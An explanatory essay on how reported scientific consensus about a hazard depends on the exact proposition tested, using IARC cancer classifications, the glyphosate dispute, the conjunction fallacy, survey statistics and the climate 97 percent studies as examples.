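# Weak and strong propositions in measuring scientific consensus on a hazard

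## What exactly do experts agree on when they agree about a hazard?

Scientific consensus on a hazard is the degree to which the relevant experts accept a statement about something that can do harm, such as a chemical, a warming climate or a new technology. Journalists and campaigners usually report it as a single percentage of scientists who agree. That percentage depends heavily on which statement the experts were asked to judge.

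Suppose a town council consults twenty toxicologists about a solvent. All twenty accept "this chemical can cause cancer", but only six accept "it causes most of the cancers in this town". Eleven accept "it is too dangerous to sell", and nine reject it. Two of the six who blame the solvent for most local cancers would still let trained users buy it, while seven who doubt that it causes most of those cancers want it off the shelves because they know of a cheap substitute. The local paper could truthfully print either "Experts unanimous on cancer chemical" or "Experts divided on cancer chemical".

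A *proposition* here is the exact sentence that a researcher asks experts to accept or looks for in their papers. A *hazard* is something that can cause harm, whatever the likelihood or size of the harm. *Risk* is how likely the harm is and how large it would be. A solvent is the same hazard in a sealed drum as in an open bucket beside a worker who breathes the fumes all day, but the risk from the open bucket is much greater. If a panel agrees unanimously that the solvent can cause cancer, it has agreed only about the hazard. Toxicologists who expect one extra cancer in a century could accept that proposition along with those who expect fifty a year.

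### Five kinds of claim

Most claims about a hazard are one of five kinds. An existence claim is that the hazard is real. A cause claim is about what produces it, a magnitude claim is about how large it is, and a danger claim is about whether that size is acceptable. A response claim is about what people should do. The table compares the five kinds using made-up sentences.

| Kind of claim | Climate | AI |
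|---|---|---|
| Existence | The Earth's surface has warmed since 1900. | Advanced AI could cause serious harm. |
| Cause | Human activity has produced more than half of the warming since 1950. | Most of the harm would come from systems pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. |
| Magnitude | Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the surface by at least 3°C. | The chance that AI causes human extinction this century is at least 5 percent. |
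| Danger | Two degrees of warming is more than the world should accept. | A 5 percent chance of extinction is more than the world should accept. |
| Response | Governments should tax carbon emissions. | Governments should license the training of the largest AI systems. |

Both cause claims in the table are *dominant-cause claims*, which attribute more than half of the effect to one factor. Someone who rejects them may still accept that the factor contributes. Danger claims also depend on a view about how much harm is tolerable and for whose benefit, which no measurement can supply, so two experts who agree on every number can still disagree about danger. Response claims are further outside the experts' expertise. For example, a toxicologist has no special knowledge of what a ban would cost or whether the substitute works.

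How we sort these claims depends on what we take the hazard to be. For the town's panel, the hazard is the solvent, so "this chemical can cause cancer" is an existence claim. If the council had started from an unexplained cluster of cancers, the same chemical would be a candidate cause. Climate scientists can point to thermometer records, but the AI sentences are largely about systems that nobody has built yet, so even the existence claim needs the word "could".

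### Three ways of measuring agreement

The most direct way to measure agreement is to send a questionnaire to a list of people who count as experts. Researchers then report the *endorsement share*, which is the number who accept the proposition divided by the number counted. Surveys that ask AI researchers how likely human extinction is use the same method, but collect a probability instead of a yes or no. The great advantage of a survey is that the researcher controls the wording. Respondents still interpret words like "serious" or "dangerous" differently, though, and many of the people on the list never reply. If worried experts are more likely to reply than relaxed ones, the share comes out too high, and the researcher can't tell by how much from the answers alone.

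Researchers can also read what experts have published instead of surveying them. Coders go through a large set of papers, often only the abstracts, and mark each one as accepting the proposition, rejecting it or taking no position. The best-known version of the 97 percent figure for climate came from a study of this kind. Low response rates matter less here, but authors rarely write out what their colleagues already take for granted, so the coders have to infer it. The result also depends heavily on the *denominator*, the papers or people that the researchers count. If 76 out of 200 papers accept a proposition, 4 reject it and 120 take no position, the endorsement share is 95 percent of the papers with a position and 38 percent of all of them. Both figures are correct, but they give very different impressions of the level of agreement.

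In the remaining method, an institution convenes a panel whose members argue over a draft and publish a joint text, usually without a percentage. The World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) works this way. Under its procedures, the panel meets for about eight days, first in subgroups for each type of evidence and then in full session (IARC, 2019). Consensus means broad agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity". The chair may poll the members if they seem far apart. The published volume may summarize other interpretations, but IARC does not release the drafts.

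The wording of a jointly signed report gets closer attention than that of most survey questions, but outsiders often cannot see how much support a given sentence had. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely...*, point to reviews of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, where scientists applying the same criteria disagreed substantially about the quality of the same kind of studies. The reports they all signed seldom showed this disagreement. Chartres, Sass and colleagues call this "flattening heterogeneity" and object that a committee's procedure can produce it without real agreement among the members.

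### Hazard without risk: the cancer agency's groups

IARC, for example, deliberately separates hazard from risk. It defines a cancer hazard as an agent "capable of causing cancer", and a cancer risk as the probability of cancer at some level of exposure. An agent can be a chemical, a virus or an occupation, such as painting. IARC names hazards even where the risk looks low, because a small exposure may be very widespread and because exposure in many populations has not been measured. It also declines to recommend regulation. In terms of the five kinds, IARC grades the evidence for an existence claim and leaves danger and response to governments.

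The grades are called groups. Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", normally requires sufficient evidence from studies of people, meaning that the panel can rule out chance, bias and confounding (another factor that accompanies the exposure and is the actual cause) with reasonable confidence. If a causal interpretation is credible but the panel cannot rule those out, the human evidence is "limited". Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic", generally requires two of three findings: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence that the agent behaves in the body or in cells as known carcinogens do. At least one of the two must involve exposed people or human cells. One finding alone generally leads to Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". Group 3 is for agents that the panel cannot classify, and does not mean that the panel has found them safe.

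IARC's classifications don't measure how much cancer an agent causes, and the terms "probably" and "possibly" have no numerical meaning in the scheme. The title of the series made this harder to see until 2019, when IARC changed it from evaluating "carcinogenic risks" to identifying "carcinogenic hazards".

Experts can agree that two things cause cancer even when one causes far more deaths than the other. In October 2015 a panel of 22 experts from ten countries reviewed more than 800 studies and put processed meat, such as bacon, ham and sausages, in Group 1, alongside tobacco smoke and asbestos. WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a question-and-answer page issued with the decision, warned that this did not make them equally dangerous. It gave estimates of about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide from diets high in processed meat, compared with about 1 million from tobacco (roughly thirty times as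 many), 600,000 from alcohol and more than 200,000 from air pollution.

Those totals combine the strength of an agent with the number of people exposed to it, so they don't show the effect on one person. An analysis of ten studies estimated that every 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18 percent. If 50 people in 1,000 would otherwise get the disease, about 59 would get it if they all ate that much. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about twentyfold, according to Harvard's Nutrition Source (*WHO report says eating processed meat is carcinogenic*). The comparison is rough because the cancers and doses differ, but no reasonable adjustment would bring the two figures close together.

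An agent with weaker evidence against it may have a larger effect. The same panel found only limited evidence that red meat causes cancer in humans and placed it in Group 2A, one step below processed meat. But WHO reported that if the associations turned out to be causal, diets high in red meat could account for 50,000 cancer deaths a year, more than the figure for processed meat.

### Glyphosate: different questions, and different answers to the same one

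Glyphosate, the most widely used weedkiller in the world, is a harder case. In March 2015 an IARC panel of 17 experts from 11 countries placed it in Group 2A, based on limited evidence in humans, chiefly for non-Hodgkin lymphoma (a cancer of the lymphatic system), sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence that it damages DNA (IARC, 2015). That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer threat to humans. EFSA's *Glyphosate* (2015) reports that all but one of the experts from the member states agreed that neither the human nor the animal data demonstrated that it causes cancer in people.

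IARC and EFSA disagreed about glyphosate partly because they asked different questions. IARC asked whether glyphosate can cause cancer, and considered it both pure and in the mixtures farmers spray. EFSA assessed only the active ingredient, because national authorities in the EU judge each commercial mixture. It also assessed risk, and set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 35 milligrams for a person weighing 70 kilograms. One can believe that a substance can cause cancer and also that the traces in food are harmless. A joint expert meeting of WHO and the UN's food agency came close to that position in 2016. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) reports that the meeting could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice, but judged a cancer risk to people from their diet unlikely.

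IARC and the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) disagree about whether glyphosate is a carcinogen, and they are judging very nearly the same proposition. Many accounts of the dispute leave this out and mention only that IARC assessed hazard while EFSA assessed risk. EFSA's later web page, *Glyphosate*, explains that under EU law ECHA assesses the hazard, EFSA assesses the risk, and the European Commission decides on approval, which for glyphosate now runs until 15 December 2033. In 2022 ECHA's committee found that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. Defending that decision, ECHA (2022) wrote that the committee does not consider conditions of use or risk, and that its definition of sufficient evidence is similar to IARC's.

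The difference between pure glyphosate and commercial mixtures does not fully explain the disagreement either, although EFSA said in 2015 that it was the main explanation. IARC replied that its finding on animals came from studies of pure glyphosate, and that it had found strong evidence that both the pure substance and the mixtures damage DNA. Chartres and colleagues, who include a former head of IARC's classification programme, reject both explanations and attribute the disagreement mostly to different interpretations of the animal studies.

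IARC and the European assessment did not use the same animal studies. IARC relies on public material, but much pesticide testing is reported in unpublished company documents, which the agency knew mainly through summaries in older regulatory reviews. Tarazona and colleagues, who worked on the European assessment, count five valid studies in rats and mice that it included and IARC's evaluation did not. IARC says that summary tables were available for some of the industry studies, but with too little detail for an independent check. Both policies are defensible, because a regulator that ignored valid experiments would be negligent, while outsiders must place a good deal of trust in a conclusion that rests on data they cannot see.

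The agencies also disagreed about the statistics. By EFSA's account, IARC saw tumours rising with dose in two mouse studies where the European reviewers found nothing significant. A standard experiment uses about 400 animals, some undosed and the rest on various doses, and old rats and mice grow tumours anyway. An analyst can compare each dosed group with the undosed one (a pairwise test) or check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises across all the groups (a trend test). The choice of test can determine whether a result is significant. In a 2009 mouse study, too recent for the older reviews IARC relied on, the increase in malignant lymphomas was significant in the trend test but not in the two-sided pairwise test, which allows for the chance that a substance lowers the tumour rate as well as raising it. ECHA's committee weighed this with the other evidence and concluded that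 glyphosate had not caused the lymphomas. Chartres and colleagues object that EFSA and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) discounted positive trends partly because the pairwise results were not significant, although the EPA's own guidelines treat a significant result in either test as enough to reject chance.

A fair answer to that objection is that with a dozen experiments and many types of tumour, some results will look significant by luck. A comment submitted to ECHA cited a reanalysis of ten of the studies, which found more evidence of tumours declining with dose than rising. (One co-author of the reanalysis had been a consultant to Monsanto, which made glyphosate.) EFSA also distrusted tumours that appeared only at high doses, because general poisoning might have caused them. IARC replied that it had seen cancers without toxicity, including some kinds that are very rare in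 untreated animals.

The agencies also weighed the human evidence differently. The Agricultural Health Study, which collected data on more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators, found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Several case-control studies, which compare the past exposure of people who have the disease with that of people who don't, did find a link. EFSA's experts leaned towards the large study. IARC thought its follow-up was too short, and IARC's own pooled analysis of all the studies found a statistically significant association. An updated analysis of the Agricultural Health Study came out in 2018, after IARC's decision. ECHA treats it as the key study and sees no cause for concern in it.

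Disagreement on this scale is less common than agreement, but not rare. Tarazona and colleagues compared 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed and found equivalent classifications for 29. Where they differed, the EU's classification was often stricter.

More evidence has not settled the question. On 8 September 2026 ECHA's committee kept to its position after reviewing a large new rat study from the Ramazzini Institute in Bologna, which had reported several kinds of malignant tumour (Henderson, *EU Reaffirms Stance That Glyphosate is Not Carcinogenic After Considering New Data*). In November scientists at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences posted reviews of the animal and human studies. *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer* (Gillam, 2026) presents these reviews as strengthening the case against glyphosate while the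 EPA reviews its own view that cancer is unlikely. *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn’t Cause Cancer*, by the blogger Health Nerd (2026), argues that they show very little. Both could quote the reviewers, who reported "a positive association" with cancers of the blood and lymph but added that chance "cannot be reasonably ruled out", which is close to IARC's definition of limited evidence. The reviewers' overall finding, that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen", is a weak enough proposition for both sides to accept.

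*Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (PBS News, 5 December 2026) described a dispute between researchers who concluded that glyphosate likely causes cancer in humans and others who maintain that it is safe and not carcinogenic "when used as instructed". Because that condition limits exposure, the second position, as worded, is about risk, while the first is about hazard. The summary does not mention that ECHA's committee rejects the hazard classification too.

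## Why does agreement usually fall as a statement gets stronger?

All of the town's twenty toxicologists accepted that the solvent can cause cancer, and six accepted that it causes most of the cancers in the town. A proposition A *implies* a proposition B if B must be true whenever A is. If the solvent causes most of the town's cancers, then it can cause cancer, so any consistent person who accepts the stronger claim also accepts the weaker one. When A implies B, the share of a consistent group that accepts A therefore cannot exceed the share that accepts B.

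A is *stronger* than B, and B is *weaker* than A, if A implies B but B does not imply A. A chemical can cause cancer without causing most of the cancers in a particular town, so the toxicologists' two propositions fit this definition. The difference between the two shares comes from people who accept B but not A, here fourteen of the twenty. If everyone who accepts B also accepts A, the shares are equal. Logically, the share who accept A can't exceed the share who accept B, but how much smaller it is depends on the evidence and on the experts.

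Adding a clause to a sentence usually makes it stronger. Suppose the council drafts a joint statement that the solvent causes most of the town's cancers and is too dangerous to sell. Six toxicologists accept the first clause and eleven accept the second, so at most six can accept the whole statement. In general, if shares *a* and *b* of a group accept two propositions, the share accepting both is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, and at least *a* + *b* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). If 90 percent of a panel accepts each of five clauses, as few as half the panel may accept all five.

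### Claims that do not line up

Many claims about a hazard don't imply each other, so agreement won't necessarily fall at each step from "it is real" to "we must act". Two of the toxicologists accept only the dominant-cause claim and seven accept only the danger claim. None of them is being inconsistent, and the danger claim has more support.

A scientist can accept that "humans have caused most of the recent warming" without accepting that "the warming is dangerous", or the reverse. One might accept the first claim and expect rich societies to adapt without much trouble. Another might attribute most of the warming to the sun and still expect ruined harvests. Similarly, a person who isn't worried about the climate may support a response such as a carbon tax because it raises money or cleans the air.

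Some climate claims form a chain in which each claim implies the next. "Human activity has produced more than half of the warming since 1950" implies that human activity has contributed to that warming, which implies that there has been some warming. In another chain, "doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the surface by at least 3°C" implies that doubling it would warm the surface by at least 2°C. Within each chain, support for a weaker claim sets a ceiling on support for the stronger claims that imply it. Only a survey can show whether a claim in one chain has more support than a claim in the other.

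### Probabilities and the exceedance share

A question that asks for a probability measures agreement with a series of increasingly strong propositions. Someone who answers 10 percent accepts "the chance is at least 5 percent" and rejects "the chance is at least 20 percent". The *exceedance share*, S(x), is the share of respondents who answer x or more. Everyone who meets a higher threshold also meets every lower one, so S(x) can only fall or stay level as x rises.

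Suppose the council now asks ten engineers how likely the old dam above the town is to fail this century. They answer 0, 0.1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 60 percent. The local paper could write at least seven different accurate headlines from these answers.

| Figure | Value | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Share answering above zero | 90% | Nine in ten engineers say dam could fail |
| S(1%) | 80% | Eight in ten engineers see at least a 1 percent risk |
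| S(5%) | 60% | Most engineers put dam risk at 5 percent or more |
| S(10%) | 40% | Most engineers put dam risk below 10 percent |
| S(50%) | 10% | Nine in ten engineers think dam will probably hold |
| Median | 5% | Typical engineer sees 1-in-20 chance of disaster |
| Mean | 13.3% | Engineers' average estimate of dam risk is 13 percent |

"Nine in ten engineers say dam could fail" and "Nine in ten engineers think dam will probably hold" describe the same group of engineers, though they look like the results of rival surveys. Eight in ten agree with both statements, because they think the dam could fail but probably won't.

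The mean is well above the median because one engineer answered 60 percent, which is almost half of the total of all ten answers. Without that answer, the mean would be about 8 percent and the median would still be 5. The mean is a poor guide to what most of the engineers think, since seven of the ten gave a lower figure. It may still be reasonable to plan with if the council doesn't know which engineer to trust.

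A median doesn't show a consensus either, because every set of answers has one, however much the respondents disagree. It is the middle answer, or the point halfway between the middle two. At least half of any group answers at or above the median, so "half of engineers see at least a 5 percent chance" adds nothing to "the median is 5 percent". Only two of the ten engineers gave that figure. The median would be the same if all ten had answered 5, or if five had answered 0 and five had answered 10, in which case none of them would believe the figure in the headline. If there were a consensus, S(x) would stay close to 100 percent up to some value and then drop steeply. For the dam, it falls from 90 percent to 10 percent between answers of 0.1 and 60, a six-hundredfold range.

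### When the stronger statement gets more support

Surveys sometimes find more support for the stronger of two propositions. Support for the weaker one is an upper limit on support for the stronger only if respondents are consistent, the same people answer both questions, they read the words the same way, and both shares are counted the same way.

People are often inconsistent about probabilities and may judge a detailed story more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. They described a woman named Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice, and asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 percent of the students chose the second answer, even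 though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a teller who was not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the wording to a teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57 percent of a new group still rated the feminist teller as more likely. In another version, students chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize, and 56 percent bet on the feminist teller, even though that bet could never have the better chance of winning. Training helped more, with 36 percent making the error in a group of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

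Expertise did little to prevent this error. Practising physicians ranked how likely a patient with a given condition was to have various symptoms. On average, 91 percent ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. Nearly all of those asked said they had not assumed the single symptom was the patient's only one.

The experiment most like a hazard survey took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group of forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, even though the combined event could only be less likely.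 The invasion supplied a plausible cause, which made the story easier to believe. In an AI survey, a narrower question also drew higher answers.

These problems were designed to produce errors, so the percentages don't show how often people make such errors elsewhere. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated a later version of the experiment with 1,032 people. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. The Linda effect reappeared and ambiguous wording did not explain it, but a problem about a second character, James, produced no effect.

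People make fewer conjunction errors when they are asked to think about 100 people. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave a higher figure for the second question. When the students were asked how many men out of 100, the error rate fell to 25 percent. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, cite a similar pattern for other conjunction problems, with error rates of 87 percent when people rank statements, 70 percent when they rate each from 0 to 100, and 22 percent when they think about 100 people.

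Ninety-six students ranked the likelihood of possible results for a runner whose best time for the mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds. Although 76 percent ranked a fast second half combined with a mile under 4 minutes above one of those two results alone, nobody ranked a mile under 4 minutes above a mile under 4:06. This is reassuring for researchers who ask the same people about several numerical thresholds. If each respondent instead gives a single probability and the researcher calculates S(x) from the answers, S(x) can't rise as x increases, because it is only a count. The conjunction fallacy remains a danger when a survey compares two different events, one of which includes the other.

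### Different people and different standards

Each Istanbul forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none of them contradicted themselves. Many comparisons of agreement likewise take the weaker proposition from one survey and the stronger from another, perhaps of a different profession in a different year. The ceiling does not apply to these comparisons, because different people answered each question. Even two random samples of the same profession will differ by chance. If exactly half of a profession accepts a proposition and a researcher draws two samples of 50, the shares accepting it will differ by ten percentage points or more over a third of the time.

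People who see only one question also choose their own standard of comparison. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) asked people to rate the size of a single number on a slider from "very very small" to "very very large". Those who saw −2 gave it an average of 2.37 on a scale of 1 to 10, and those who saw 2 gave it 1.58, though presumably all of them knew that 2 is larger. A negative number probably brings other negative numbers to mind, and −2 is large for a negative number. In a more famous result of this kind, people rated 9 as larger than 221, but this turned out to be caused by the answer scale. The scale ran from 1 to 10, and many people gave the number 9 a rating of 9. The result reversed on a scale up to 1,000.

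"Serious" and "dangerous" have the same problem. A toxicologist asked whether a solvent is a serious hazard probably compares it with other solvents, while an epidemiologist asked about a virus may compare it with the 1918 influenza. If 70 percent of the toxicologists and 50 percent of the epidemiologists say yes, we can't conclude that experts worry more about the solvent.

### What "could" and "significant" mean to different readers

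Although "the dam could fail" is literally true at any probability above zero, few people seem to hear it that way. In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Kucharski describes an online quiz in which people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026) tabulated the answers of 5,174 people in *Tidy Tuesday*. The median for "could happen" was 40 percent, and the middle 80 percent of answers ran from 15 to 60. "Realistic possibility" was the vaguest phrase, with a range from 25 to 80, although Kucharski says it officially means 40 to 50 percent in Britain.

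An engineer who uses "could" only for chances of at least 15 percent would reject "the dam could fail" after estimating the chance at 10 percent. If all ten engineers used the word this way, only three would accept that sentence, while eight would accept "the chance is at least 1 percent", which is the stronger proposition when "could" is read literally. The quiz can't show how common this usage is. Respondents gave the number a phrase conveys, which may be higher than the lowest chance at which they would agree to it, and they were volunteers, mostly from Britain and the United States.

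The word "significant" is especially ambiguous because it has a technical meaning as well as an everyday one. A statistician calls an effect significant if chance alone would rarely produce a result so large. In a trial with 100,000 patients, a drug that lowers blood pressure by half a point could easily pass that test, even though the effect is too small to justify prescribing it. Two experts may both accept that "human activity makes a significant contribution to the problem" when one thinks it contributes 5 percent and the other 80 percent.

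### A changed denominator

A stronger proposition can also get a larger share of agreement than a weaker one if researchers count different people for each. Suppose 200 experts receive a questionnaire with a weaker proposition, "this factor contributes to the problem", and a stronger one, "this factor is the main cause".

| Proposition | Accept | Reject | No position | Share of all 200 | Share of those with a position |
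|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 150 | 10 | 40 | 75% | 94% |
| Stronger | 90 | 20 | 90 | 45% | 82% |

Agreement falls from the weaker proposition to the stronger one, whether it is measured among all the experts or only among those with a position. But a reader who sees 75 percent of all experts accepting the weaker proposition in one article, and 82 percent of those with a position accepting the stronger one in another, will think that agreement rises. The drop is 30 points among all the experts and 12 among those with a position. It is smaller in the second group because many of the experts who don't accept the stronger proposition take no position on it, and so are left out. The "no position" climate abstracts raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

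Excluding people who don't answer can make agreement higher for the stronger proposition than for the weaker one, even when both shares are calculated the same way. Anyone who denies that the factor contributes must also deny that it is the main cause, so if everyone answered both questions, at least as many would reject the stronger proposition as the weaker one. But some respondents skip questions. If 16 of the 20 who reject the stronger proposition had left it blank, agreement among those who gave a position would be 90 out of 94, or 96 percent. That is higher than the 94 percent for the weaker proposition, even though no expert holds inconsistent views.

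### The price of a safe statement

Anyone can get a high endorsement share by weakening the proposition enough. All ten engineers would agree that the dam will either fail this century or not, but the council would learn nothing from their agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* traces this principle to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, who proposed in 1952 that the more likely a proposition is to be true, the less information it carries. One of their measures of content is 1 minus the probability, so a certainty scores zero. According to the encyclopedia's *Karl Popper*, Popper drew on the same relationship in holding that scientists should value improbable theories, because a theory with more content is easier to test.

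People make this trade-off in everyday speech. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe it as a choice between a coarse estimate, which is more likely to be right, and a fine one, which is more useful. Quillien, Bramley and Lucas (2025), in *Lossy encoding of distributions in judgment under uncertainty*, give the example of someone who thinks Germany has a 45 percent chance of winning the World Cup, France 40, Brazil 10 and Italy 5. "Germany or Italy will win" is more likely to be true than "Germany will win", but it is a worse guess because the listener will assume that Italy has a better chance than France. "Some country will win" is certain to be true but doesn't help the listener predict which one.

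People may judge Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller partly because the longer description is more informative. *Good Guesses* (Dorst and Mandelkern, 2021) argues that people who are unsure of an answer balance accuracy against informativeness. Tversky and Kahneman had considered a similar explanation and thought it incomplete, since people also make this error in bets and numerical estimates, where a more informative answer has no advantage.

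If experts answer questionnaires this way, some of them will reject weak propositions that they believe to be true. The engineer who puts the chance of failure at 2 percent might refuse to sign "the dam could fail" because the town would take it as a warning. Other speakers like weak wording because it protects them. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* describes pundits who use "may" and "could" so that they can claim credit if the event happens and escape blame if it doesn't.

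Strong propositions can win wide agreement when the evidence is good enough. Few specialists would dispute that smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, a far stronger claim than that smoking can cause cancer. The trade-off between agreement and information holds for a fixed body of evidence and a fixed group of experts. The council, for example, has ten engineers and no new inspection of the dam. Nine of them agree that it could fail, but that is true of any dam, so it doesn't help the council decide whether to spend money on this one. Four accept that the chance of failure is at least 10 percent, a claim that might well persuade the council to pay for repairs.

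## Do climate scientists agree that humans contribute to warming, or that humans are its main cause?

Journalists, politicians and some scientists have cited the same figure, 97 percent, both for the claim that humans contribute to global warming and for the dominant-cause claim, that humans have caused more than half of it.

The difference affects estimates of future warming. Scientists estimate how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide partly by comparing the warming so far with the greenhouse gases people have added. In a guest post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, Hobbs (2015), a critic of the 97 percent figure, starts from a published estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2.0°C. That estimate attributes all of the observed warming to greenhouse gases. If greenhouse gases caused only half of that warming, Hobbs calculates,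 the estimate falls to 1.0°C, and the case for rapid cuts in emissions becomes much weaker.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has grown more confident since 1990 that humans contribute to warming. That year it wrote that the warming so far was about as large as natural variability. In 1995 it saw "a discernible human influence on global climate". In 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had "likely" caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years, and in 2007 it changed "likely" to "very likely". In 2013 it judged it "extremely likely" that humans had caused more than half of the warming since 1951. In 2021 it called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger* describes this as the panel's most definitive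 statement. The 2021 statement is more confident than the 2013 one, but its proposition is weaker, because humans can have warmed the atmosphere without causing most of the warming.

### What each study asked

Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, classified the abstracts of 928 papers for *Beyond the Ivory Tower* (2004). Lynas, Houlton and Perry did the same with a random sample of 3,000 later papers for *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021). In *Expert credibility in climate change* (2010), Anderegg and colleagues inferred scientists' views from public statements the scientists had signed.

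The other five studies used questionnaires. Doran and Zimmerman (2009) surveyed Earth scientists, and Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus revisited*, repeated the survey ten years later. Stenhouse and colleagues (2014) surveyed the American Meteorological Society, and Carlton and colleagues (2015) surveyed scientists from many fields at a group of large American universities. Verheggen and colleagues (2014) sent their questionnaire to people who had published on climate, and made a particular effort to include public critics of mainstream climate science. If a study reports results for both a broad group and a narrower group of specialists, the table lists the broad group first.

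| Study | Group | Sentence tested | Denominator | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreskes, 2004 | Papers on "global climate change", 1993–2003 | Greenhouse gases have likely caused "most of the observed warming over the last 50 years" | 928 abstracts | 75% (25% took no position) |
| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | Earth scientists; actively publishing climatologists | "human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing mean global temperatures" | 3,146; 77 | 82%; 97% |
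| Anderegg and colleagues, 2010 | Signers of public statements on climate; the 200 with the most climate papers | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused "most" of the warming in the second half of the 20th century | 1,372; 200 | 66%; 97% |
| Verheggen and colleagues, 2014 | Respondents with a position; those with more than 10 climate papers | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused "over half of global warming since the mid-20th century" | 1,461; 623 | 84%; 89% |
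| Stenhouse and colleagues, 2014 | Climate experts who publish mostly on climate | Humans are "a contributing cause" of the warming of the past 150 years; the cause is mostly human | 124 for both sentences | 93%; 78% |
| Carlton and colleagues, 2015 | Scientists in many fields; those who mainly study climate | Temperatures have risen, and human activity is "a significant contributing factor" | 698; 306 | 92%; 97% |
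| Lynas and colleagues, 2021 | Climate papers, 2012–2020 | Humans cause climate change (explicit or implied, with or without an amount) | 2,718 abstracts; 849 with a position | 99.85% did not reject; 99.53% accepted |
| Myers and colleagues, 2021 | Independently confirmed climate experts | The Earth is warming "mostly because of human activity such as burning fossil fuels" | 153 | 98.7% |

Two of the 97 percent results, from Doran and Zimmerman and from Carlton and colleagues, measure agreement that human activity is a "significant contributing factor", which may mean much less than half of the warming. We can't tell from either result how many respondents would have accepted "more than half".

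Oreskes and Anderegg tested stronger propositions, but with indirect evidence. Oreskes counted papers on the effects of climate change, or on ways of limiting it, as implicitly accepting the IPCC's statement about "most" of the warming. A study of how forests store carbon presumably takes for granted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but it need not assume anything about the human share of warming since 1950. *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013) later rated nearly the same papers by stricter rules and found that 28 percent accepted the consensus, compared with Oreskes's 75 percent. Neither team found any papers that rejected it. Anderegg and colleagues used signed declarations as evidence of scientists' views instead of surveying them, but a scientist may sign a declaration while disagreeing with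 one of its sentences.

Answers can also change when the question leaves out the time period. Bray and von Storch asked climate scientists whether climate change is mostly the result of human causes, and 40 percent agreed in 1996 and 53 percent in 2003. The question did not say which climate change it meant. When Bray repeated the survey in 2008, 36 percent of respondents took the term to mean any change in climate, at any time and for any reason. Someone thinking of the ice ages could disagree with the statement and still attribute all of the warming since 1950 to humans.

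Saying that greenhouse gases caused more than half of the warming is different from saying that humans did, because people also emit particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Suppose that greenhouse gases produced 60 percent of the observed warming, natural causes produced another 60 percent, and these particles cancelled 20 percent. Greenhouse gases would then account for more than half of the warming, but the net human contribution would be only 40 percent. Few scientists hold this view, since the IPCC's best estimate leaves almost nothing for natural causes. Still, the result from Verheggen and colleagues does not by itself show how many scientists attribute most of the warming to human activity as a whole.

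A slightly larger share of specialists accepted the stronger wording of Myers and colleagues than the weaker wording of Doran and Zimmerman. In 2009, 75 of 77 specialists accepted the weaker sentence, and in the later survey 151 of 153 accepted the stronger one. The difference is tiny, and the logical ceiling does not apply because the two surveys asked different people.

### The seven levels

The most famous 97 percent figure comes from Cook and colleagues, who rated the abstracts of papers. They searched a database for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global warming" or "global climate change", found 12,465, and kept 11,944 after removing those that had no abstract, were not about climate or had not been peer-reviewed. The raters were volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against mainstream climate science. Two of them rated each abstract without seeing its authors,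 journal or date. They initially disagreed about the level of endorsement for a third of the abstracts. After comparing their ratings, they still disagreed about 16 percent, and another person decided those.

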